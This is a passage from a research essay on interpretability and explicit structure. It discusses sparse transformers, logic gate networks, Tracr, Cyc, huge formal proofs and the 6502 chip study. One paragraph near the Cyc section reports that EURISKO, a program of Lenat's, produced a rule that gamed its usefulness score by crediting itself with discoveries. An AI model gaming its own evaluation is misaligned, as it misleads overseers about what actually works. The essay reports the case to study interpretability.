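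Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied the same problem in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, using about 16,000 syllogisms and eight smaller models. Probes for validity and plausibility both worked best about three-quarters of the way through the layers. This suggests that the two kinds of information are located at the same depth, but doesn't show that they share a direction. The researchers then built a steering vector from the difference between activations that led to correct judgements and those that led to biased ones.

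The vector reduced the content effect in six of the eight models when the prompt contained no worked examples. In Llama 3.2 1B, the effect fell from 44 points to 6 and accuracy rose from 58% to 74%. In Gemma 2 9B, the effect fell from 8.5 points to 1.9, but accuracy also fell, from 85.0% to 83.3%. The three-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 did not benefit at any strength. These uneven results from using one vector per model suggest that logic and plausibility are not entangled in the same simple way in every model.

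For models that did not respond, Valentino and colleagues chose the steering direction separately for each argument. Their method finds the stored training arguments whose activations are closest to those of the new one, checks whether most of them are valid, and steers accordingly. This improved accuracy by up to 15 percentage points, which suggests that the activations contain usable information about validity even when the model answers wrongly. However, the lookup in effect judges whether the argument is valid before any steering takes place, so part of the gain may come from the lookup rather than from any logical inference by the model.

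Another response is to judge validity outside the language model. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes an entry in a competition that scored systems on accuracy and low content effect together. The entry added formal verification to a language model, and *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) paired a small model with a logic prover. A prover uses only the form of an argument, so the meaning of the words cannot affect its result. However, the language model still has to translate the sentences into that form, and its learned knowledge can affect the translation.

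## Networks built or trained to have explicit structure

People design logic provers to have explicit steps. Researchers can also give a neural network explicit structure, for instance by restricting its connections or building it from logic gates. This allows a fairer test than comparing a logic circuit in one model with stored facts in another, because researchers can change the structure while keeping the task the same.

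### Transformers with most of their weights set to zero

The closest thing to a controlled comparison is *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), in which OpenAI researchers trained transformers similar to GPT-2 on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They started with all the weights and gradually kept fewer, until about one in a thousand was nonzero in the sparsest models.

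A neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few entries of the residual stream, which makes it hard for the model to spread a concept over many of them. According to the online post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, this limit also rules out the accidental connections that overlapping features cause in ordinary models.

The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which a model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they fixed everything outside the circuit at its average activation. They counted single neurons and single entries of a vector as nodes, and single nonzero weights as edges. The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of dense (ordinary) models that predicted the training text equally well.

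In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

1. At the opening mark, the first MLP layer computes two values. The first is positive for either kind of mark. The second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first value as its key, so at the end of the string it attends to the opening mark.
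3. The head copies the second value to the end of the string. A positive value makes the model close with a double mark, and a negative value with a single one.

This fits premise 2 almost perfectly, since identifiable components carry out each step. Gao and colleagues spent about a day interpreting each of three circuits. One circuit determines whether a list should end with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the earlier tokens, and the model closes the list with two brackets if the average is high. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05, less than a single bracket among 10. From this, Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would mistake long nested lists for flat ones, and both it and dense models of similar ability did.

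The sparse connections did not show what the nodes meant. Gao and colleagues inferred this from what activated each node, and checked their descriptions with activation patching. Some nodes in the string circuit kept the same meaning across all the training text, but others did not. The string circuit's four main components have 41 edges in total, and the circuit uses only 9 of them, so the explanation covers only part of what those components do. The main components of the bracket circuit have 283 edges, and the researchers doubt that anyone could trace that circuit without examples of the task.

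Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of equal ability, both to train and to run. At a fixed size, sparser models are easier to interpret but worse at predicting text, though making the models larger improves this trade-off. Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and a survey from November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still describes this as a challenge.

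### Whether the small circuits belong to the model

Part of the 16-fold difference could come from how the researchers measured size. They mainly counted edges, and a model with few weights per node will tend to have circuits with few edges. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) counted nodes instead, using models trained on short stories. The sparse models had smaller circuits on two of the three tasks, but only two of them did on the third.

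Drori then tested whether the search for a small circuit could find one that the model doesn't use. In the original task, the model had to continue a sentence with "he" or "she" to match a name, and a circuit of about 10 nodes could do this. In a nonsense version, the correct continuation was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was correct more than 95% of the time. It seems that removing the right parts of a network can produce a behaviour the network never learned.

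Circuits for sensible tasks could be misleading too. One task used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which should continue with "him". The two names always had opposite genders during the search, so a circuit could succeed by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. The full model was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it must usually have matched the first name. But many of the 77 successful searches found circuits that got nearly all of the same-gender sentences wrong.

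Drori blames the search method and does not conclude that sparse training is a dead end. Drori also set removed nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues replaced them with their average values. Using averages may give more faithful circuits, but in Drori's models it gave circuits of about 100 nodes for choosing a pronoun. A commenter suggested removing random or adversarially chosen subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, so that a circuit cannot succeed merely because the effects of the removed nodes cancel out.

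Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided this search by studying one weight at a time. They set a weight to zero and had a language model write a short Python rule describing where the predictions changed. They then restored the weight only where the rule applied, to see whether this repaired the predictions on new text. Drori's models included a sparse and a dense one with the same architecture and training text. The rules passed this test for 9.6% of the nonzero weights in the sparse model and 1.5% in the dense one. In OpenAI's model, the figure was 15%.

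The nine incoming weights of one neuron in OpenAI's model mattered in different cases, such as one-digit or three-digit numbers, even though the neuron looked like a general number detector. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim stress that their rules describe when a weight matters, not what it computes. Most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models failed the test, though some might have passed if the rules could describe more than a few neighbouring tokens.

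### Restricting activity or attention instead

Activations can be made sparse as well as weights. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small model on children's stories, allowing only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer to be active at a time. A language model then wrote a description of each neuron they sampled. The descriptions predicted with 86.6% accuracy whether a neuron was active, compared with 60.5% for a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing.

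The sparse model continued "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to" with "eat". When the researchers left only 11 MLP neurons on, one of which responded to hunger, "eat" kept 95% of its probability. Across further prompts, the median number of neurons needed for this was 12. The model relied on something it had learned about hungry people, not on deduction, and the neurons are readable because the code is sparse. This suggests that readability depends more on how a network encodes information than on whether it is reasoning or recalling.

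The researchers then trained a dense layer to imitate the sparse one. Each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse neurons. As with the AND gate in two codes, the encoding changes while the function stays roughly the same.

In a small experiment in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) trained two transformers to add two-digit numbers, penalising one for the number of positions it attended to. Both gave correct answers. The ordinary one spread information about each digit over all the positions. The penalised one attended to the digits it had to add, and then to the carry only if there was one. So a transformer can learn something close to the school method, but nothing in ordinary training favoured that method.

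In OLMo-7B, an existing model, the same approach removed all but 0.44% of the attention connections and increased the loss only from 2.25 to about 2.29. Across several tasks in OLMo and GPT-2, circuits needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections. The MLP layers stayed dense, so the method makes it easier to see where information moves but not what it is.

In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) approximated a weight matrix as the product of two sparse matrices, without retraining the model. They applied this method to models with up to 27 billion parameters (Qwen3.5-27B). Each dimension shared by the two matrices acts as a unit with few incoming and outgoing connections, which researchers can switch off separately. Circuits built from these units needed fewer connections than those from competing methods.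 Exact factorisations into dense matrices did not have this advantage, so the advantage came from the sparse connections and not merely from splitting up the matrix.

The researchers replaced only one matrix in the 27-billion-parameter model, but all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small. After further training, the modified GPT-2 Small reached a loss of 3.44. A model trained to be sparse from the start, with the same number of nonzero weights, reached 3.45 but used over 100 times as much text. The new units still needed labels. The researchers examined six units from a circuit for comparing numbers, and four seemed to concern numbers, quantities or measurements. They warn against assuming that every unit has a single meaning.

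Ordinary models may also have more usable structure than one would expect from their polysemantic neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a language model's computations can be described as sparsely with its MLP neurons as with sparse autoencoder features.

### Networks made of logic gates

If explicit logic were enough to make a network interpretable, a network made only of logic gates should be easy to understand. *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues, 2022) showed how to train one. Each unit has two inputs, which are chosen at random before training and then stay fixed. For each unit, training selects one of the 16 possible functions of two true-or-false inputs, such as AND, OR or XOR.

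Gradient descent works by making small changes, so during training every value can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, like a probability. AND becomes ab, OR becomes a + b − ab, and XOR becomes a + b − 2ab. Each unit also has a probability p_i for each of the 16 gates f_i, and it outputs their weighted average:

output = Σ_i p_i · f_i(a, b)

Suppose a is 0.9, b is 0.8, and only three gates still have any probability.

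| Gate | Probability | Output of the gate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.7 | 0.72 | 0.504 |
| OR | 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.196 |
| XOR | 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.026 |
| Whole unit | 1.0 | | 0.726 |

If a higher output would have reduced the network's error, training makes OR more probable, because its output is above average, and the other two less probable. Most units eventually converge to one gate. After training, the researchers kept only the most probable gate in each unit, which changed accuracy on handwritten digits by less than 0.1 percentage points.

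The resulting networks range from very small to very large. The last row of the table comes from *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues, 2024), which reused small trees of gates across all parts of an image.

| Task | Gates | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Three artificial puzzles (the MONK problems) | 72 to 144 | 91–100% |
| Predicting income from census data | 1,280 | 84.8% |
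| Recognising handwritten digits | 384,000 | 98.5% |
| Sorting small photographs into ten classes | 5.12 million | 62.1% |
| The same photographs, with reused trees | 61 million | 86.3% |

A person can check any gate in these networks in a moment, but the networks reach their answers by counting active gates, not by deduction. The gates in the last layer are divided into groups, one for each possible answer, and the output is the answer whose group has the most active gates. In a heartbeat classifier described in *Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks as Lightweight Hardware Classifiers* (2026), up to 2,000 gates can be active for each answer.

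Petersen and colleagues counted how often each type of gate appeared in a photograph classifier with four layers of 12,000 gates. "A implies B" was rare, and the last layer mostly used XOR and its negation. Each vote for a class in such a network is an exact logical formula, but its inputs are at most 16 randomly chosen facts about the brightness of pixels. Training does not require the formula to correspond to a recognizable feature such as a wheel or an ear.

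People have fully understood some very small gate networks. In *Differentiable Logic Cellular Automata*, Miotti, Niklasson and colleagues (2025) trained gate circuits to control grids in which each cell updates according to its neighbours. A circuit that learned to draw a checkerboard used only six gates, one of them redundant. Nobody seems to have published a comparable explanation of an image classifier with millions of gates.

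Yue and Jha (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Differentiable Logic Networks*, made the gates easier to interpret by having the network also learn its connections and the thresholds that turn numbers into true or false. They could then extract rules from the trained networks. Their data came in tables with column headings, so the inputs to each rule already had a known meaning. Images have no such labels for their features.

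### Transformers compiled from known programs

Researchers usually have no right answer to check their explanation of a trained network against. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) provides one by compiling a readable program into the weights of a transformer. For example, a program might calculate what fraction of the letters so far are "x". In the compiled transformer, an early component marks each "x" with a 1 and every other letter with a 0, and an attention head averages these marks. Anyone who tests an interpretability method on this transformer already knows what the correct explanation is.

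In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) tested a method that puts an adjustable switch on every connection between a model's components. The switches are trained to turn off as many connections as possible while keeping the model's answers close to the original ones. The method perfectly recovered the known circuits in two Tracr models. Bhaskar and colleagues report, however, that the circuits it finds in large trained models can still have hundreds of connections.

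Recovering the program is harder than finding the right connections. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a network to translate compiled weights back into code. It reproduced over 30% of the test programs exactly, and over 70% of its programs behaved like the originals. The rest were wrong, even though the weights came from short programs. Trained weights are much messier, and Lindner and colleagues doubt that anyone will ever compile a full language model with Tracr.

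Researchers have also used networks whose mechanisms are known to find problems with the tools for tracing features. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a small network that computes logical functions in several steps. A cross-layer transcoder, the kind of tool Anthropic uses in its attribution graphs, could replace a chain of steps with a sum of single steps that gave the same outputs. A researcher who relied on it to study deduction could see the right conclusion and miss the intermediate ones.

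The model trained on children's stories provides a similar check for ordinary text, because researchers know exactly which neurons are active. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina measured how closely two kinds of dictionary recovered what those neurons write to the residual stream. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, a transcoder scored 0.71 on average and a sparse autoencoder 0.47.

### Extracting rules from a trained network

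Researchers can also train a network normally and translate it into rules afterwards. Petersen and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Brudermueller and colleagues, who turned networks trained on two medical datasets into random forests, and then into circuits of AND and NOT gates. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) instead uses a trained network to train a logic network like Yue and Jha's. *Triadic Concept Analysis for Logic Interpretation of Simple Artificial Networks* (2026) produces a weighted sum of logic trees. It avoids ordinary decision trees because their outputs jump when an input crosses a threshold.

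A translation can lose accuracy even when the original network is tiny and its task is purely logical, as the decision trees for Palumbo and colleagues' 2-SAT network did. An exact translation avoids this but can be far longer than the procedure it describes. Suppose a network computes whether an odd number of 20 switches are on. A chain of 19 XOR gates can compute the same answer. A decision tree must check all 20 switches on every path, because any one of them could reverse the result, so it needs 2^20 endpoints, or about a million. Writing a separate rule for every combination that gives the answer "odd" takes 524,288 rules.

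One of the MONK problems poses a similar difficulty, because its rule is that exactly two of six attributes have their first value. In Petersen and colleagues' comparison on this problem, decision trees and rules learned from examples by standard methods scored only 68–70%, while a logic gate network scored 90.9% and an ordinary neural network 100%. Trees and rule lists therefore suit some logical functions much better than others, and a network may have learned a function that they express badly. The 19 XOR gates describe the switches far better than a million-branch tree does, although neither description shows what the switches control.

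## What happens when a structured system becomes very large

The chain of 19 XOR gates and the list of 524,288 rules describe the same behaviour of the same switches, and both consist entirely of explicit logic. A person could check the gates in a few minutes, but checking the list at ten seconds a rule would take two months without a break. A system's size may therefore matter more than its type to someone trying to understand it.

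### The argument from size

Steven Byrnes argued, in reply to John Wentworth's essay about labels, that a structured system can become too large to interpret. Byrnes thought a probabilistic program would often need far fewer unlabelled parameters than deep learning to solve the same problem. If the program needs 5 and the deep learning model needs 5,000, the program is plainly easier to interpret. If they need a trillion and a quadrillion, the program may still be easier in some sense, but nobody can interpret either.

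The program is a thousand times smaller than the network in both cases. At ten seconds a parameter, a person could read the small program in under a minute and the small network in about 14 hours. The large program would take 317,000 years to read, and the large network would take 317 million years.

*Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (1a3orn, 2023) gives a reason to expect both numbers to be large. It argues that models are hard to read mainly because of the domain they learn, rather than because they consist of matrices. The small networks that learned modular addition also consist of matrices, yet researchers explained much of what they do with a formula. A language model has to represent whatever people write about, including things that don't exist. 1a3orn therefore expects any model that predicts text as well as a transformer to be very hard to interpret at first, whatever its parts are.

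Nobody has built a model of that quality from different parts, so the prediction is mostly untested. The weight-sparse transformers give a partial test. Their circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of equally good dense models of the same Python code, so a model's form does matter when the domain is fixed. But a 16-fold reduction would still leave a lot to interpret in a model with billions of weights.

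Byrnes (2025) argues in *Inscrutability was always inevitable, right?* that anyone who hopes to write a legible general intelligence faces a dilemma. If the human-written source code contains facts such as "tires are usually black", it also has to cover the tires that aren't black and the black ones that don't look black because they are muddy. The code would become too long for anyone to understand. If the source code doesn't contain such facts, it must define a learning algorithm that finds out about tires for itself. That algorithm might be short and clear, but what it learns could still be inscrutable, as happened with GPT-3, whose learning algorithm was also short and clear.

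A more mathematical essay by Cole Wyeth (2025), *Glass box learners want to be black box*, discusses the second branch of the dilemma. Wyeth thinks someone could write a fairly short algorithm for intelligence, which would then learn and modify itself until it looked like noise. This view rests partly on Shane Legg's theorem that a predictor that can learn every sequence up to a given complexity must itself be about that complex, where complexity means the length of the shortest program that produces the sequence. It also rests on an argument from data compression. A program can use any visible pattern in a file to shorten it, so a file that can't be shortened any further looks random. If learning is a kind of compression, a system that has learned a great deal should look random too.

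Wyeth calls the essay intuitive speculation, and its last step is the weakest. Trained networks are not compressed to the limit. Researchers can remove many of their weights with little loss, and the modular addition network used 512 neurons to carry out one formula. Legg's theorem is also about predictors that succeed on every sequence up to some complexity, whereas a language model only has to succeed on the kind of text people write. Even so, a system that stores a great many unrelated facts can't have a short complete description, though that description can still be readable, as the list of athletes and their sports was on a small scale.

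### How builders might keep a large system manageable

One reply to Byrnes is that people who want a complex artifact to be secure restrict how they build it, rather than building an arbitrary one and securing it afterwards. It can be fairly easy to prove things about a program written in a clean formal language, while every attempt to prove even modest claims about a file of machine code from the internet may fail.

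The same reply used the Collatz problem to show that even a small system can be hard to analyze. The problem concerns a rule that is applied repeatedly to a whole number, halving it if it is even and otherwise tripling it and adding 1. Starting from 27, the sequence climbs to 9,232 and takes 111 steps to reach 1. The rule is simple, but mathematicians have spent decades trying to prove that every starting number reaches 1. If a messy system contains a process like this, its designers may be unable to prove what it will do. The remedy is to build systems using methods that never produce such processes.

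Restrictions of this kind can work at any size. Alex Khripin reported that it was trivial to guarantee that a linear model of his physical system would always give a higher output when a given input rose, even where there was no data. Getting the same guarantee from a complex neural network took considerable effort. But if a network has only ReLU neurons and no negative weights, raising an input can't lower any neuron's output, so it can't lower the final output. A computer can verify that a network has no negative weights by checking the sign of each one, even if there are a billion, and nobody has to know what any neuron represents.

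But such a network can't compute XOR, because the output of XOR has to fall when the second input comes on. Most useful restrictions probably also prevent a network from computing some functions. The guarantee covers only one property that somebody thought of in advance, and doesn't ensure that the output is right.

Another reply is that even if nobody could read a billion learned concepts, the designers might know their format: each one is a data structure of a certain type, which the rest of the system uses in a certain way. One commenter imagined a module that turns sensory data into beliefs, a known algorithm that updates them, and another that chooses actions and scores them with an explicit function. People could then prove theorems about how the system handles its beliefs without reading most of them. Someone else suggested that a model of the world could stay unreadable as long as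 the system's values, which might be much simpler, were clear.

This is close to what Wentworth conceded when he imagined researchers discovering that a neural network runs a known algorithm on a huge Bayes net. A sceptical reader of his essay made a rough guess that if 1,000 units of work separated today's large networks from networks we could trust with critical decisions, converting one into a fully labelled Bayes net would cover between one and five of those units. People would still be overwhelmed, even with a few paragraphs of accurate explanation attached to each of a billion nodes. The reader allowed, though, that the conversion might be worth more in combination with other methods.

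People already use some very large structured models. A researcher in probabilistic programming cited the Unity game engine, Pixar's RenderMan, which models light, and the GLEAMviz epidemic simulator as examples. No one understands the whole of any of these programs, but the researcher considered them far more interpretable than learned networks. But the people who built them chose the parts and divided the work so that each person needed to understand only some of the parts. Byrnes accepted that such programs were useful, but doubted that a learned model of the whole world, perhaps a billion times more complicated than the small examples, would stay readable in the same way.

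### Thirty million sentences of common sense

The best real case is Cyc, an attempt to write down common sense in formal logic. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat started it in 1984 and worked on it until his death in 2023. According to Liu's *Cyc*, a 2025 history of the project, it grew to 30 million rules, took 2,000 person-years and cost $200 million. At ten seconds a rule, reading them all would take 9.5 years without a break.

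Cyc's assertions are individually easy to understand. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) gives examples such as "You have to be awake to eat" and the fact that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. Cyc's builders also chose the labels and checked every assertion by hand, advantages that Wentworth's unlabelled models lack.

Cyc's answers are also easy to trace. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) gives an example in which a person sees their daughter take her first step, and Cyc is asked whether the person is smiling. Cyc assumes the person is not smiling and looks for a contradiction. It combines "a daughter is one of her parent's children" with "people love their children" to get "people love their daughters". It then applies the rules that a first step is an accomplishment, that the accomplishments of people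 we love make us happy, and that happy people smile. This contradicts the assumption, so the answer is yes, and the chain of rules is the explanation. Cyc also records where each rule came from.

Most of these rules are true only by default. For example, not every parent loves their child. Lenat and Marcus therefore describe Cyc's results as strong arguments rather than proofs, and accept that a long chain can lead to an error. Cyc often produces arguments a hundred steps long. If each step held in 99% of cases, independently of the others, all hundred would hold only 37% of the time, so a person could find each step reasonable and still be wrong to trust the conclusion.

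To deal with this, Cyc collects arguments for and against each answer and applies further rules to choose between them. Most Spaniards speak Spanish at home, but suppose that Fred is a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria and that most people there speak Basque. Cyc concludes that Fred speaks Basque, because the argument about Vitoria is more specific. Predicting an answer therefore requires knowing every relevant argument, not only the one that looks convincing.

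### Predicting what Cyc will conclude

The possible conclusions far outnumber the rules. Lenat and Marcus estimate that one step of reasoning from everything in Cyc would yield tens of billions of new statements, and a few more steps would yield trillions of trillions. Nobody could check all of these for mistakes in advance.

The same growth makes compact descriptions possible. Cyc would need about a hundred million rules to record that no moose is a mouse, and the same for every other pair among the 10,000 most common types of living thing. Instead, its builders gave it the biological classification and one rule: if neither of two groups falls under the other, assume that they have no members in common. Someone who knows this rule can predict Cyc's answer for any of these pairs. General rules like this do much to make large structured systems manageable, and they depend on regularities in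 the subject as well as on the use of logic.

Other parts were harder to treat this way. Each of Cyc's early assertions had a number showing how certain it was. Lenat explains that builders of expert systems were tempted to adjust the fourth or fifth decimal place so that one rule would slightly override another. This became unmanageable when dozens of people were inventing numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules. Each number was visible and had an agreed meaning, but its effect depended on numbers that other people had chosen. The team replaced most of the numbers with plain statements that one assertion was more likely than another.

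The team also put assertions into separate contexts, so that "you can usually see people's noses" doesn't conflict with "you cannot see anything", which applies in total darkness. This helps a reader by limiting how many rules can interact. But Liu reports that by 2010 there were more than 20,000 contexts, some 50 levels down in the hierarchy, and that a trained specialist could need several minutes to choose the right one for a new assertion.

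Even someone who knew every relevant rule couldn't be sure what Cyc would answer. Its language is so expressive that drawing every valid conclusion is impossible in practice, and Lenat says the team gave up completeness, the guarantee that the system will find whatever follows from its rules. Cyc may therefore miss an answer that a logician could derive from its assertions, depending on its reasoning programs and how long they may run.

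### Debugging Cyc

Cyc had 20 specialised reasoning programs in 1989 and over 1,100 by 2023. One of them handles questions such as whether Austin is in the Milky Way. A general prover would have to search for a long chain of locations, each inside the next. The specialised program has already worked out and stored every such chain, so it looks up the answer.

The Cyc team wrote many of these programs while debugging. When Cyc gave right answers too slowly, the team showed its chain of reasoning to human experts and asked how they avoided such cumbersome steps. This often led to a new reasoning program, sometimes with its own way of storing the facts. The readable traces helped the team improve Cyc, which supports the claim that explicit structure is useful even in a huge system. But the repairs also made the system larger and left the same knowledge stored in several forms.

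Cyc called its general theorem prover only as a last resort. Lenat reports in a footnote that the team noticed more than a million queries in a row had reached the prover and timed out, and that this had been going on for decades. About ten years before the 2023 paper, they "quietly turned the general theorem prover off", and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a bit faster. The most general and principled part of the design had contributed nothing for years, and the builders learned this by collecting statistics on its behaviour, much as an interpretability researcher learns about an attention head by ablating it.

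Errors in the knowledge were easier to understand once someone had found them. Liu recounts that Cyc once inferred that a bronze statue would still be a statue after it melted. Its assertions included the fact that bronze stays bronze when it melts, but not that a statue has to keep its shape. Anyone who sees this explanation knows what to add. It is harder to think of the question that exposes the error, because the 30 million assertions don't show which obvious fact is missing.

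EURISKO, an earlier program of Lenat's, shows that a rule can be readable and still puzzle the person who built the system. EURISKO wrote its own rules of thumb and scored each by how useful it had been. One new rule soon had almost the highest possible score, but when Lenat examined it, he couldn't see what was so good about it. He discovered only by monitoring it that whenever the program made a promising conjecture, the rule added its own name to the list of discoverers. Reading the rule's text wasn't enough to explain its success, which came from how it interacted with the scoring system.

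Former employees of Cycorp, the company that develops Cyc, described similar trouble with the software in an online discussion that Liu quotes. One described spending whole days looking through systems that were written 20 years apart and did much the same thing, with no indication of which still worked. Another wrote that programmers often hand-coded answers that Lenat, Cyc's chief designer, believed it had derived from general principles, and that he would be confused about why some things were hard. The accounts are anonymous, and Liu treats them as unverified.

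Outsiders have had little chance to judge Cyc. The computer scientist Vaughan Pratt questioned it in a short session in 1994 and, according to Stanford Magazine, thought its knowledge and reasoning fell short of what had been claimed. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) calls the system proprietary and complex, and suggests that being closed may explain its small influence on research. No one seems to have measured how well people can predict its answers. Its builders' accounts support the argument from size on prediction, but count against it on tracing and repairing a single answer, which was still possible at 30 million assertions.

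### Proofs that people can check but not read

Mathematical proofs allow a cleaner test, because every step has to follow from earlier ones and a computer can check them all. *Solving and Verifying the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) is about triples such as 3, 4 and 5, where 3² + 4² = 5². It proves that the whole numbers from 1 to 7,824 can each be coloured red or blue so that no such triple is all one colour, but that this is impossible for the numbers from 1 to 7,825.

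They turned the question into a satisfiability problem, like the 2-SAT formulas that the small transformer learned but much larger. Each number has a variable that is true if the number is red and false if it is blue. The triple 3, 4, 5 then gives two clauses, "3 or 4 or 5" and "not 3 or not 4 or not 5". The first rules out an all-blue triple and the second an all-red one. A solver running on 800 processors for about two days showed that no assignment satisfies all the clauses for the numbers up to 7,825. The proof took up about 200 terabytes.

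At 25 characters a second, a person would need roughly 250,000 years to read that much text. A much simpler program than the solver can check the proof without any information about what the variables stand for, so we can be very confident that the result is true. But the proof doesn't explain why the colouring fails at 7,825 rather than at some other number. Its steps are discrete and exact, as in the first premise's description of inference, but they are far from few.

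The length of a proof can also depend heavily on how someone writes it. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, the company's AI model, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). A 76,000-line version followed on November 25, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed both with his own computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

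At ten seconds a line, the first version would take more than five years to read and the second about nine days, though the hypothesis hadn't become any simpler. Line counts are a crude measure, since a proof can be shorter because it relies more on results already in a library. But a reduction of more than 200 times in five days suggests that the first description anyone finds of something can make it look much more complicated than it is. This also bears on 1a3orn's argument, because even if a domain sets a minimum size for any model of it, the models people have may be much larger.

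The checks by the Lean community and Rubinstein established that the proof is correct, but not how well anyone understands it. Alpöge describes how he found the proof, guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). A mathematician who wants to understand a proof usually looks for the few ideas that make the rest routine. They could check every line without finding those ideas, and someone who already has them may not need to read most of the lines.

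### A processor that engineers already understood

This gap can also appear in smaller systems. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers and games consoles. Enthusiasts had reconstructed its complete wiring from photographs, so the researchers could simulate all 3,510 transistors and record everything that happened. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours, and analysed the chip with methods that neuroscientists use on brains.

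One method was to disable each transistor in turn, as a neuroscientist might study the effects of damage to one part of a brain. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect on whether the three games started, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three from starting. Disabling any one of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two of the games. No part of the chip is specifically for Donkey Kong, so it would be misleading to call a transistor that only this game needs a "Donkey Kong transistor". It might belong to a circuit for adding numbers that Donkey Kong uses at startup and the other games don't.

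Other methods also found real but not very informative patterns. The activity of some transistors varied with the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although those transistors don't directly control brightness. Statistical summaries of the whole chip's activity revealed the clock signal and the signals for reading and writing memory. The results did not explain how the processor works.

Engineers do understand this chip, because they know how to group its parts. A few transistors form a logic gate, gates form adders and registers, and these carry out a short list of instructions, which make up the games. None of these levels is hard to learn. The researchers had perfect data about the lowest level and a description of behaviour at the highest, but their methods didn't reveal the levels in between. This counts against the original claim, since the processor consists entirely of logic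 and these methods still couldn't explain it. It also counts against size being decisive, because the chip's 3,510 transistors are fewer than the parameters in Byrnes's small neural network.

The study is less discouraging for neural network interpretability than it might seem, because Jonas and Kording mostly recorded activity and disabled single parts while the chip ran whole games. Researchers who study language models can also use activation patching. A similar approach on the processor would be to run single instructions, such as adding 2 and 3 and then 2 and 4, and compare what changes. That would probably have revealed the adder much sooner, though designing the test would be easier for someone who already knew that processors have instructions.

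### How hard it is to find an explanation

Computer scientists have also studied how the work of finding an explanation grows with a model's size. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) considers models that take a list of yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no answer, and examines several questions someone might ask about one decision.

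Two of their questions use the idea of a sufficient reason, which is a set of input values that settles the answer whatever the other inputs are. Suppose a bank uses a decision tree that checks for stable employment first, then checks debt on both branches, and the bank refuses everyone with high debt. For an applicant with a stable job and high debt, the path to refusal includes both facts. But high debt is a sufficient reason by itself, so the path is longer than it needs to be.

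| Question about one decision | Decision tree | Single artificial neuron | Network with several layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do these input values settle the answer? | fast | fast | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of values that settles it? | NP-complete | fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| If we fix these values, how many settings of the rest give a "yes"? | fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |
| How few inputs would have to change to reverse the answer? | fast | fast | NP-complete |

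"Fast" means the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. For the other entries, the worst-case time of every known method grows much faster, roughly doubling with each added input. NP-complete problems are the hardest of those whose solutions are quick to verify. coNP-complete problems have counterexamples that are quick to verify, and #P-complete problems require counting solutions. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are thought to be harder still, and would probably remain hard even for a computer that could solve every NP-complete problem instantly.

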